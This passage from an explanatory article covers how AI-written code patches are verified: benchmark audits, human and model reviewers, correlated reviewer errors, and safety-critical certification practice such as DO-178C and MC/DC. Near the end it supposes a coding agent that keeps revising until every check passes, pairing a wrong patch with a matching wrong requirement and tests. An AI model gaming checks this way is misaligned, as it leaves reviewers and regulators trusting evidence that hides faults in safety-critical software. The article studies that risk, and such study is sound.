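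Even so, patches were more likely to pass the hidden tests when their specifications passed the audit. The team audited the specifications that Claude had written alongside its patches in four rounds with Nagini, without showing the judges the patches or their test results. Of the patches whose specifications passed, 2.1% failed the hidden tests, compared with 22.3% of those whose specifications did not. A rejected specification is therefore a reason to examine a patch more closely, but not to reject it, since more than three quarters of such patches passed the hidden tests.

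### How many passing patches were wrong

The team also had an agent audit the patches that Claude had written from the issue alone. For each patch that passed the hidden tests, the agent looked for a new test that the reference patch would pass and Claude's would fail. The audit overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, or about 31.5%, which reduced the success rate from 85.0% to 58.2%. *SWE-Proof* reports the share of passing patches overturned as 26.8%, but that is the drop in percentage points across all 500 issues. According to one part of the appendix, nobody has run this audit, although the main results include it, so the exact figure is uncertain.

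Some of these patches may be correct, because the audit treats the reference patch as the right answer. The team discarded tests of behaviour that the task didn't require, but it used a specification based on the reference patch to decide what the task required. When researchers examined a sample of the differences PatchDiff found, they could not determine in most cases whether the patch was wrong.

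On SWE-bench Pro, which has much larger tasks, the audit cut the success rate from 61.2% to 17.4%. If the audit is right, 72% of the passing patches are wrong. However, larger patches leave more room for both mistakes and harmless differences, and the audit can't fully distinguish between them.

### Formal and English specifications

The team concludes that only a formal specification closes the gap between passing the tests and being correct. In its experiment, it gave Claude either a formal specification or a list of requirements in structured English, such as "when the user deletes an object, the system shall clear its identifier". Requiring a proof lowered the success rate by 0.9 points on average with the formal specifications, while an audit lowered it by 17.8 points, from 97.8% to 80.0%, with the English requirements.

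The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the two groups of patches faced different checks. A prover and three judges checked the patches written from formal specifications, whereas an agent searched the patches written from structured English for behaviour that differed from the reference. Nobody ran that search on the patches with proofs, and according to the appendix, the results don't show structured English to be weaker. On the hidden tests, which were the same for both groups, the patches written from English did slightly better (97.8% against 94.0–96.2%). Most of the benefit seems to come from stating precisely what the patch should do, whether or not a machine can check the statement.

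The results on SWE-bench Pro, where the reference patches change about ten times as many lines on average, support the same conclusion. On the 242 tasks with a complete set of specifications, Claude solved 61.2% unaided, 73.1% with English requirements, 55.8–59.9% with a correct formal specification, and about 50% when it had to write its own formal specification. The team suggests that the formal specifications led Claude to focus on a small part of the necessary change. The English requirements often listed existing behaviour that the patch had to preserve, which is easy to write in a sentence but laborious to model formally, and this may explain some of the difference.

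### Changes that a contract cannot observe

For 22 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the team could not write a specification that distinguished the old code from the new with any of the three verifiers. The team's contracts describe the values a function computes, and these patches changed something else. Sixteen renamed or moved code, two changed how other code calls a function, two changed an internal data structure, and two changed effects outside the program's values, such as how the program starts another process.

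If a maintainer asked only for `days_in_february` to move to a different file, the Gregorian contract would hold before and after the move, even if the patch moved the function to the wrong file. An ordinary one-line test that imports the function from the requested file would catch that mistake.

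## Having people and models review a patch

Tests and proofs check only the requirements that somebody wrote down. A reviewer can also consider whether those requirements are right and whether the patch causes problems that nobody thought to test for.

### What tests and proofs leave to a reviewer

Sometimes the author misunderstands the request and the specification is wrong too. If the February function belonged to a program for old British parish records, it would need the Julian calendar for dates before 1752, and Patch C would be wrong for 1700 despite its proof. Someone who knows what the program is for might notice the error.

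A correct patch can also break other code that relied on the fault. Suppose an interest calculation already works around the original fault by subtracting a day from February 1900. Once Patch C corrects the function, the calculation uses 27 days instead of 28. Even if no test covers the calculation, a reviewer can find the problem by searching for everything that calls the function.

Projects also have rules that requests for changes don't restate. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, that was supposed to leave certain extra fields out of the library's output under some conditions. The first version did this by changing a public data format. A reviewer pointed out that this would break other people's code and suggested adding a new parameter instead. Either version would have passed a test of the requested feature.

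### A procedure for the reviewer

A reviewer who starts with the patch can easily adopt its author's reading of the request. The order below makes that less likely.

1. Read the request before the patch, and write down what a correct patch must do. Note any question that the request leaves open.
2. Compare the patch with that list, then search for other code that depends on what it changes.
3. Support each objection to the patch's behaviour with a concrete input, the patch's output and the reason that output is wrong. "The leap-year logic looks incomplete" is not enough. "For 2000, Patch B returns 28, but the Gregorian rule gives 29" is. Run the input before sending the objection.
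4. If an objection concerns a rule of the project, name the rule or point to code that follows it. Label everything else as a suggestion.
5. Record the verdict as accept, reject or undecided. If it is undecided, write down what would settle it, such as an answer from the person who made the request.

Model reviewers can follow the same order. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) describes a prompt that has a model list everything the code must do, then check the code against each item.

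### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed

In a March 2026 study, METR asked four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches as they would review any contribution. Two of them maintain scikit-learn, one Sphinx and one pytest, all projects in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches and failed the other 31. METR used the failed patches, which covered 27 issues, to check whether the tests were rejecting good patches. It found that they had done so for only one issue.

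The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without knowing who or what had written each patch. This precaution matters because people seem to be more wary of AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers about how willing they were to accept a change without asking for an explanation if it had passed automated checks. For changes that only reorganise code, 146 reviewers were less willing to accept an AI's work than a person's, and 21 were more willing.

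The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which their projects had merged. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so that a model with a merge rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points, which implies that the maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

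Some of the rejected patches worked, so this gap does not measure how many patches were incorrect. The maintainers' main reason for each rejection was that the patch failed to solve the problem, broke other code or had poor code quality. Poor quality included long-winded code and code that ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers found more functional faults among its passing patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 did worse than Anthropic's models.

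Conditions were also less favourable than in ordinary work. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually can. The maintainers could not run the projects' automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now more than a year old, so current models may do better.

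### Turning reviewers' rules into tests

He and colleagues measured how often newer models break the kind of rule that came up in the Pydantic review. They built 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects around requirements taken from real review comments. Each task has one set of tests for the fault and another for the reviewer's requirement. In one task, a program must report an error when it receives an unsupported type of data, and the reviewer requires the error message to name the type.

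Four models produced 644 patches that passed the tests for the fault, and 221 of them (34.3%) broke the reviewer's requirement even though the instructions stated it. When the instructions left it out, about 49% of passing patches broke it. GPT-5.5 broke it least often, at 29.5% with the requirement stated and 45.4% without it. Stating the requirement lowered the share of faults that the other three models fixed by between 3 and 10 percentage points. Each model attempted each task only once under each condition, so the smaller differences could be chance.

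Some of the hardest requirements were to extend a fix to similar cases. GPT-5.5 failed to meet 37% of these requirements after fixing the reported fault, which is essentially the mistake in Patch A.

These rates probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary work, because the experiment used deliberately planted faults and included only tasks where a natural fix could break the requirement. But the results give maintainers a good reason to write down any rule they keep repeating in reviews, since agents follow a stated rule more often and a test can then enforce it.

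### How far reviewers agree

Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers per patch. All five agreed on 118 patches (62%). If every patch were equally hard and the developers judged independently, each would have about a 91% chance of giving the majority answer, since 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62. Real patches differ in difficulty, so one developer's verdict is probably more reliable than this on easy patches and less reliable on hard ones.

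Reviewers can agree on a wrong verdict. None of the 35 developers maintained the projects, so all five reviewers of a patch could have misunderstood what the program was supposed to do.

Maintainers also disagree (see METR's 68%), but often about details. They judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. A project can avoid some of these disputes by recording separately whether a patch works and whether its style is acceptable.

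### How often model reviewers are wrong

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three models judge patches by reading each patch and its issue, without being able to run the code. The patches came from 35 versions of a coding agent, each working on the same 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Li compared the models' verdicts with the results of the benchmark's tests.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude models a harder review task but better tools. The models could read the whole project, run commands and write their own tests. All 90 patches, written by agents for Django, had passed the benchmark's tests, but the researchers counted 55 as wrong, nearly all because they failed the stronger tests from SWE-ABS.

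| Study | Reviewer | Incorrect patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li (reading only) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 10% |
| Li (reading only) | GPT-5 mini | 66% | 13% |
| Li (reading only) | GPT-6 Sol | 40% | 22% |
| Shen and colleagues (running code) | Claude Haiku 5.5, high effort | 51% | 11% |
| Shen and colleagues (running code) | Claude Sonnet 5.5, high effort | 49% | 9% |
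| Shen and colleagues (running code) | Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 45% | 6% |

Li's figures are medians across the 35 agent versions. Comparing the two studies can't show how much running code helps, because Li's incorrect patches would have failed ordinary tests, while the other study's had passed them. Where tests exist, running them is better than asking a model to guess the outcome. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) gives similar advice for security patches, where model judges agreed with test runs about 80% of the time and sometimes rejected a valid patch because its code differed from the developers' fix.

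Both models accepted fewer wrong patches when they reasoned more, though Opus improved little beyond medium effort. Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort, 47% at medium and 45% at high. Haiku accepted 78% at low effort and 51% at high, with much of the improvement between medium and high. A high-effort review cost about 12 cents with Opus and less than a cent with Haiku.

In the earlier example, 270 of 1,000 patches passed the tests, and 190 of those were correct. If Opus reviewed the 270 at high effort with the error rates in the table, it would accept about 179 correct patches and 36 incorrect ones. The chance that an accepted patch is correct would rise from 70% to 83%.

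The true error rates may be lower, because some of the stronger tests check behaviour that the issue never mentioned. Another model judged that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches and did not require it for 32. High-effort Opus accepted one of those 6. Across all models and settings, 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch described the defect that made it wrong, so a maintainer should read a model's comments even when the model accepts the patch.

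The wrong rejections were not all nonsense either. Of 27 such reviews, 18 pointed to a real defect that the developers' own fix shared.

Better agents make mistakes that are harder to catch. When Li compared incorrect patches for the same issue, the model reviewers accepted those from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. A reviewer's measured error rate may therefore be too low once a project switches to a stronger coding agent. The agents' explanations don't seem to be the cause, since showing the reviewers an agent's final message changed the reviewers' average false acceptance rates by less than two points.

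### Asking a model for reasons, evidence or a rubric

Asking a model reviewer to explain its verdict can make it reject more correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five older models on short functions that the models could not run. On a set of basic Python exercises, GPT-4o rejected 36% of correct solutions when it had to answer only yes or no, and 88% when it also had to explain and fix any fault. Its false acceptance rate fell from about 4% to nearly zero, so the longer prompt mostly made it stricter. The effect was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and inconsistent for one of the other models.

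When the five models wrongly rejected a patch, 48% of their explanations made a broad claim that the logic was faulty, often without giving an input that triggered the fault. Another 14% relied on a requirement the model had invented. Requiring reviewers to supply a failing input would show that many of these objections are unfounded, since the reviewer or the maintainer could run it. The Claude reviewers that could run code backed 216 of their 232 rejections with a concrete demonstration.

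A rubric, a written list of what a valid fix must do, can stop a reviewer from inventing requirements, but the rubric may be wrong. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model with a rubric rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed tests reproducing the bug. The most common complaint was that the patch had not addressed the root cause. Some rejections came from inaccuracies in the rubric, and five mentioned compilation errors even though the patches had passed their tests. A person should therefore check the rubric before a model applies it to many patches.

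Another option is to adjust a model reviewer to match engineers' past decisions. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) reports that such a model rejected 83 patches in a trial, and engineers considered 72 of them unacceptable. Its rejections are therefore fairly trustworthy, but these figures don't show how many bad patches it accepted.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

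Suppose a model takes the complaint about 1900 to mean that no century year is a leap year. It writes Patch B, a test that requires February 2000 to have 28 days, and then a favourable review of the patch. The patch has a passing test and an approval, but both depend on the same misreading. A second copy of the model could easily misread the complaint in the same way.

People who work separately also make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, examined the idea of making software reliable by running several versions and taking a vote among their outputs. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification. On a million test inputs, two or more versions failed together 1,255 times. If their failures had been independent, this would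 have happened about 126 times. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different students made mistakes in the same parts.

The effect on reviewing is easy to calculate. If two reviewers each miss a share *m* of incorrect patches, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

With *ρ* = 0, the reviewers err independently, and a fraction *m*² of the incorrect patches gets past both. With *ρ* = 1, they miss the same patches, so the second reviewer catches none that the first missed. The table applies this to the 270 passing patches, with reviewers who each accept 45% of incorrect patches and reject 6% of correct ones. The maintainer merges a patch only if every reviewer accepts it, and *ρ* is the same for both kinds of error.

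| Review | Correct patches merged | Incorrect patches merged | Chance that a merged patch is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 80 | 70% |
| One reviewer | 179 | 36 | 83% |
| Two, independent | 168 | 16 | 91% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 173 | 26 | 87% |
| Two, correlation 0.9 | 178 | 34 | 84% |

Results from Shen and colleagues give a rough estimate of the correlation between two real reviewers' errors. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their errors had been independent, both would have accepted about 13 of the same patches. They both accepted 21, a correlation of about 0.57. Adding Haiku's review to Opus's would have stopped only five more wrong patches. Other pairs could be less correlated, because these models come from the same company and some of their shared errors may be patches that were acceptable after all.

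Voting works only if the reviewers make different mistakes. Li found that a majority vote among the three models, from Google and OpenAI, did not remove their tendency to judge some agents more leniently than others. On a separate set of customer-service conversations, four models were biased in different directions, and combining their verdicts cancelled out much of the error.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a model reviewing code without an outside specification can only check the code against itself. Giving the second reviewer different evidence may therefore help more than choosing a different model. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) cites an experiment in which different models that voted on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% when the evidence came from independent sources.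 For the February function, one reviewer could read the patch while another, without seeing it, used a published calendar to work out the answers for several century years. Standards for safety-critical software require some forms of independence.

Even a review by the patch's own author can help if the author did little checking the first time. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) reports that reviewing its own drafts helped OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 but not Claude Opus 4.7, probably because Claude had already caught most of the errors a second reading could find.

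## Approving patches to safety-critical software

Failures in some software, such as the programs that fly aircraft, shut down reactors or deliver radiation to patients, can kill people. A company that changes such software usually has to convince a regulator or outside assessor that the patch is safe. The standards for this work rely on written requirements, documents and independent checks, because no practical amount of testing could show that the software is reliable enough.

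### How much testing a very low failure rate takes

The usual target for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not unreasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

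If a program fails at random at an average rate of *λ* failures per hour, the probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*λt*). A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below *λ* must keep testing until a program with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of lasting so long. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *λt* has to reach 3. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, that means three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take about 342 years. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the general rule that a rate of 10^−*x* per hour takes 3 × 10^*x* failure-free hours for 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10^*x* for 99%.

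Littlewood and Strigini also work out what a tester with no prior opinion should expect after *t*₀ failure-free hours. The chance of a further *t* hours without failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another ten is 99%. That might be good enough for a website, but on an aircraft it would allow a failure on one ten-hour flight in a hundred. Even after a billion hours without a failure, the chance of another billion is only 50%.

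Testers fix each fault they find, so the program improves during testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate this improvement. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applied one to a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. The target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, for a system that handles ten inputs a second. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

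Testing takes less time for a system that receives few inputs and that testers can run quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected test time would fall from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years if the system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second. But a flight control system handles about ten inputs a second, and testers cannot reduce that rate.

Another idea is to run three separately written versions and use the majority output. If the system received one input a second, each version failed on one input in a million, and their failures were independent, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the chance of failure in a given hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. In an experiment with student programs, Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same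 inputs. Measuring how often the versions fail together would take as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

### What a patch does to earlier evidence

A long record of failure-free operation is evidence only about the version that ran, so it doesn't carry over to a patched version. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the harm from a bad fix is "unbounded", since a patch for a rare fault can introduce a common one. In their view, operation can give confidence in the patched program only if it runs for a long time with no failure caused by the fix.

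The risk that a patch will introduce new faults can be a reason to leave a known fault alone. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also cite evidence that fixes to large systems eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. A maintainer should therefore compare the harm from a known, rare fault with the risk in the patch. Patching will be the better choice if the fault could be fatal and the change is small enough to check thoroughly.

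Failure-free running also counts as evidence only if future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developer had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS signals. When assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. No record of operation with GPS available would have revealed the problem.

One response is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By Ladkin and Littlewood's figures, it is feasible to support that rate with 95% confidence, because it takes about 30,000 successful demands in a row. The plant then needs a separate safety mechanism to provide the rest of the required reliability.

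### What aviation requires for a change

According to Littlewood and Strigini, the committee behind the aviation industry's software standard looked for a numerical limit on software errors and concluded that no available method gave trustworthy results. The current version of the standard, DO-178C, instead lists objectives for how a company specifies, writes and checks its software.

The number of objectives depends on the worst effect of a failure. Ansys' *What is DO-178C?* gives the counts below. An objective "with independence" requires someone other than an item's author to verify the item.

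| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, with possible loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Statement, decision and modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous, with possible serious injuries or deaths | 69 | 18 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major, with discomfort or minor injuries | 62 | 5 | Statement |
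| D | Minor, such as a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 | None |

Level E, for software that cannot affect safety, has no objectives. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, lists the same totals but says 33, 21, 8 and 5 of the objectives must be met with independence. The difference is three at every level, so the two companies probably classify one small group of objectives differently. Anyone preparing for certification should check the counts in the standard itself.

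The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way to comply with its rules. For a change to software approved under earlier versions of the standard, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) requires an analysis of the change's impact, followed by whatever verification the analysis calls for. Suppose the February function helps an aircraft's computer decide whether its navigation data has expired, and a company wants to install Patch C. The work would go roughly as follows:

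1. Identify the approved version that the patch will modify, the problem report it answers and everything it could affect. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) includes tools, hardware, configuration data and code that the patch leaves unchanged but may affect. Here the list includes every function that calls `days_in_february`, especially any that already works around the fault.
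2. Check the requirements before the code. If they omit the 400-year exception, correct them first.
3. Derive tests from the requirements, with at least one for each part of the Gregorian rule. Add abnormal inputs, such as the year 0, and check that the program handles them safely.
4. Trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace the code back to a requirement. The line `if year == 1900` in Patch A would have no requirement behind it.
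5. Run the tests that the impact analysis calls for, and measure the coverage that the software's level requires.
6. Have someone other than the author verify the items that need independence, and record the results for the regulator.

A file can be complete and still contain inadequate evidence. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes the standard as treating whether evidence is present and whether it is adequate as separate questions. A test report counts only if it demonstrates the property that the company cites it for. If the report for Patch C listed only the years 2023 and 2024, it would be genuine but would not show that the patch handles either century rule.

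### Modified condition/decision coverage

Tests for Level A software must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A condition is a single true-or-false expression, such as `year % 4 == 0`, and a decision combines conditions with operators such as "and" and "or". MC/DC requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision on its own. In the simplest form, this takes a pair of tests for each condition, in which only that condition changes and the outcome changes too.

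| Year | `year % 4 == 0` | `year % 100 != 0` | `year % 400 == 0` | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | False | True | False | 28 |
| 2024 | True | True | False | 29 |
| 1900 | True | False | False | 28 |
| 2000 | True | False | True | 29 |

Patch B has only the conditions for 4 and 100. The tests for 2023 and 2024 differ only in the condition for 4, and the tests for 1900 and 2024 differ only in the condition for 100. The answer changes in both cases, so the three original tests give Patch B full MC/DC even though it is wrong for 2000.

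Patch C adds the condition for 400, which is false in all three tests. A tester can show its effect by adding the year 2000, which differs from 1900 only in that condition and has a different answer. The original tests achieve full MC/DC on Patch A and on the faulty function that all three patches replace. Of the four versions, a coverage tool would report a gap only in Patch C, which is the correct one.

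Like ordinary coverage, MC/DC cannot reveal a missing rule, but tests written from requirements can. Developers working from the requirement that years divisible by 400 are leap years would test 2000 regardless of the patch, and Patch B would fail that test. This is why the standard has developers write tests from requirements before measuring coverage. A gap in coverage may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code does something nobody asked for. For Patch C, developers would trace the gap to the missing test for the 400-year requirement.

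MC/DC can still expose conditions that the tests never properly exercise. It needs at least one more test than a decision has conditions, so four tests are enough for the three independent conditions in Patch C, whereas trying every combination would take eight. However, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report a survey in which many developers thought the requirement was difficult to meet and exorbitantly expensive.

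### Proofs and tools as evidence

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, explains how a company can use proofs to meet some of the standard's objectives. The FAA allows such supplements to be used only with the main standard. A proof that Patch C meets the Gregorian contract could reduce the need for some tests of the source code, but the company would still have to check the requirement and test the compiled program on the aircraft's hardware.

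A separate document, DO-330, covers tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is trustworthy enough for its job. A company must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to skip or automate work that the standard requires and doesn't check the tool's output. How strict the qualification must be depends on what an error in the tool could do. Under the FAA's scheme, a tool whose output becomes part of Level A software needs TQL-1, the strictest of five levels. A tool that only checks such software needs TQL-5, the least strict, because it might miss an error but cannot add one. The requirement rises to TQL-4 if the company also uses the tool's results to justify skipping other work.

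Under these rules, a language model that writes a patch needs no qualification if people verify the patch as fully as they would verify a colleague's. If the company skipped that verification for Level A software, the model would need TQL-1, which seems far from achievable for a system whose output nobody can predict from its design. A model that replaced a human reviewer would probably need only TQL-4 or TQL-5. The company would still have to define which errors the model must find and show that it finds them reliably, but current model reviewers accept many incorrect patches.

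### Standards in other industries

Other industries also demand more evidence when a failure could do more harm, but their labels are easy to confuse. The letter A marks the most critical software in aviation and the least critical in cars and medical devices.

| Standard | Field | Least to most critical | Position on MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft | E to A | Required at Level A |
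| IEC 61508 | Industrial safety systems | 1 to 4 | Highly recommended at level 4 |
| ISO 26262 | Cars | A to D | Highly recommended at level D |
| IEC 62304 | Medical devices | A to C | No particular coverage measure required |

IEC 61508 sets a target failure rate for each level. At level 4, a function that runs continuously must fail less than once in 100 million hours. Ladkin and Littlewood note that the standard recommends development methods but does not require a demonstration that the software itself meets the derived target. They know of very few cases in which a company has demonstrated the rate to an assessor. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at level 4 but also states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

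IEC 62304's maintenance rules require the manufacturer to investigate each reported problem, identify the cause if possible and assess the risk before changing the software. A series of accidents in the 1980s shows why identifying the cause matters.

### The Therac-25 repair

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

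After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, engineers from the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, could not reproduce the failure. They suspected a fault in a switch that reported the position of the turntable, which moved the equipment that spread and shaped the beam. They changed the switch mechanism and the software that read it. The company then announced that the machine was safer by at least five orders of magnitude, although it admitted that it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

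Four more patients then received overdoses. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, a physicist and an operator reproduced the failure that had injured two of these patients. If the operator corrected the treatment settings within about eight seconds, the software could miss the correction and set up the machine wrongly. The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, came from a different fault. The software added one to a counter on each pass through a set-up routine, and could skip a check of the turntable when the counter was at zero. The counter could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could switch on with the turntable in the wrong place.

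The counter fault was hard to find but easy to repair, because the software only had to set the counter to a fixed nonzero value. The Hamilton repair had no fail-to-pass test, since nobody could make the old version fail on demand. The engineers could show that the new switch mechanism worked, but not that it would have prevented the accident. When a company cannot reproduce a dangerous failure, it is safer to stop using the machine or add a protection that works whatever the cause. The Therac-20, an earlier model, had the same fault in handling quick corrections, but separate hardware safeguards kept it from overdosing patients.

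### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small configuration file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed, including machines at airlines and hospitals. Falcon was not certified as safety-critical, but people depended on it in places where a failure could do serious harm.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the software. The definition of one kind of detection rule had 21 fields, but the program that applied the rules received only 20 values. The tests, like the rules in earlier updates, had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches any value, so the program never read the missing one. The July update contained the first rule that required a particular value there, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed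 Windows.

CrowdStrike's automatic validator for such files approved the update because it was built on the same mistaken assumption as the rule, that the program would receive 21 values. Running the rule in the real program would have exposed the mistake. CrowdStrike later added tests with specific values in every field, a check on the length of the list, and a gradual rollout for updates of this kind.

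Many companies treat configuration as safer than code and test it less. The FAA's best practices include configuration data in the impact analysis, especially when a change activates a function. DO-178C requires a company to verify the data together with the program or to test the program over the data's whole permitted range. Either approach would have required a test with a specific value in the 21st field, because the July file contained such a value and the definition permitted it.

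### Code written by AI

Regulators have so far concentrated on AI that runs inside an aircraft rather than on ordinary code that a model wrote. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on its first AI proposal (AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025)). The proposal covers systems built with supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and EASA plans to extend it to generative AI later (Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*). EASA also invited comments until 12 August 2026 on a third issue of its concept paper on AI. The FAA's 2024 roadmap recommends building on existing safety requirements and proceeding step by step (AIN's *FAA issues first artificial intelligence roadmap* (2024)). The FAA's 2017 circular on airborne software remains in force,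 with no separate rules for code written by AI.

This arrangement makes sense if approval should depend on the evidence for a patch rather than on who wrote it. DO-178C requires many checks of programmers' work because programmers can't be assumed to be reliable. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) argues that safety-critical industries already accept tools whose inner workings nobody has certified, as long as qualified people verify the output within an approved process. Its argument concerns engineering models and documents, not certified flight code, but the same reasoning applies. If Patch C passes tests written from the requirements, has the necessary coverage and passes an independent review, it should not matter whether a person or a model wrote it.

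Researchers are trying to produce such evidence automatically. In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) had language models write an adaptive cruise control system in a loop with static checks, tests and simulation. In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, Wei and Zhu (2026) argue that AI code accepted with little review has no path to certification under DO-178C, IEC 61508 or ISO 26262. Their system, FORGE, passes a model's Java code through a series of formal verification tools. They describe the result as a step toward certification and consider it an advantage that the developer never has to read the formal models. But an independent reviewer would still have to compare those models with the requirements.

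The case for new rules is that the existing ones were written for authors who try to build the right thing and sometimes make mistakes. A coding agent may keep revising until every check passes. Suppose an agent writes Patch B and a detailed requirement that a leap year is divisible by 4 and not by 100. It then writes tests for 1900, 2023 and 2024, and links the requirement to the code and the tests. The file has complete traceability, full MC/DC and no failed tests. A person could produce the same file, but an agent can produce hundreds like it in a day, and a reviewer must check each one against the original Gregorian rule.

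Littlewood and Strigini's analysis of development methods, which predates coding agents, gives this view some support. If a method has succeeded on all of *n* earlier projects, and the tester starts with no other information, the expected chance of success on the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give only 92%, and even that applies only if the new project resembles the old ones. Replacing human authors with coding agents is a large change, so the good safety record of certified aircraft software is weaker evidence about software that agents write under the same rules.

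Which view is right depends partly on the software's level. At Level A, the rules require independence for 30 or 33 of the 71 objectives, depending on how they are counted. At Level C, they require it for only 5 or 8 of 62, so the author may check most of the work. That was a reasonable way to save effort when the author was an engineer with no reason to optimise against the checks, but it leaves much more room for a file like the one for Patch B.

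Having different engineers write and review a patch may also not be enough. If both use the same model, they can satisfy the independence rule and still share the model's misreading of the requirements. Under the existing standard, a company can remove much of this risk by having someone write tests from the requirements without using the model, and holding those tests out for the certification record.

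## Grading and training coding models

A coding benchmark tests hundreds of patches and reports the share that passed. An error in its tests can therefore distort a comparison between models as well as the verdict on one patch. If a developer also uses the tests to train a model, the error can change how that model behaves.

### How an issue becomes a score

SWE-bench and most of its successors build their tasks from work that developers have already finished:

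1. Find a merged change that resolved an issue on GitHub and came with tests.
2. Restore the project to its state just before that change.
3. Identify the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.
4. Give the model the issue and the old code, but not the tests.
5. Apply the model's patch and run the tests. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes.

The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, and a model's score is the share it resolves. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

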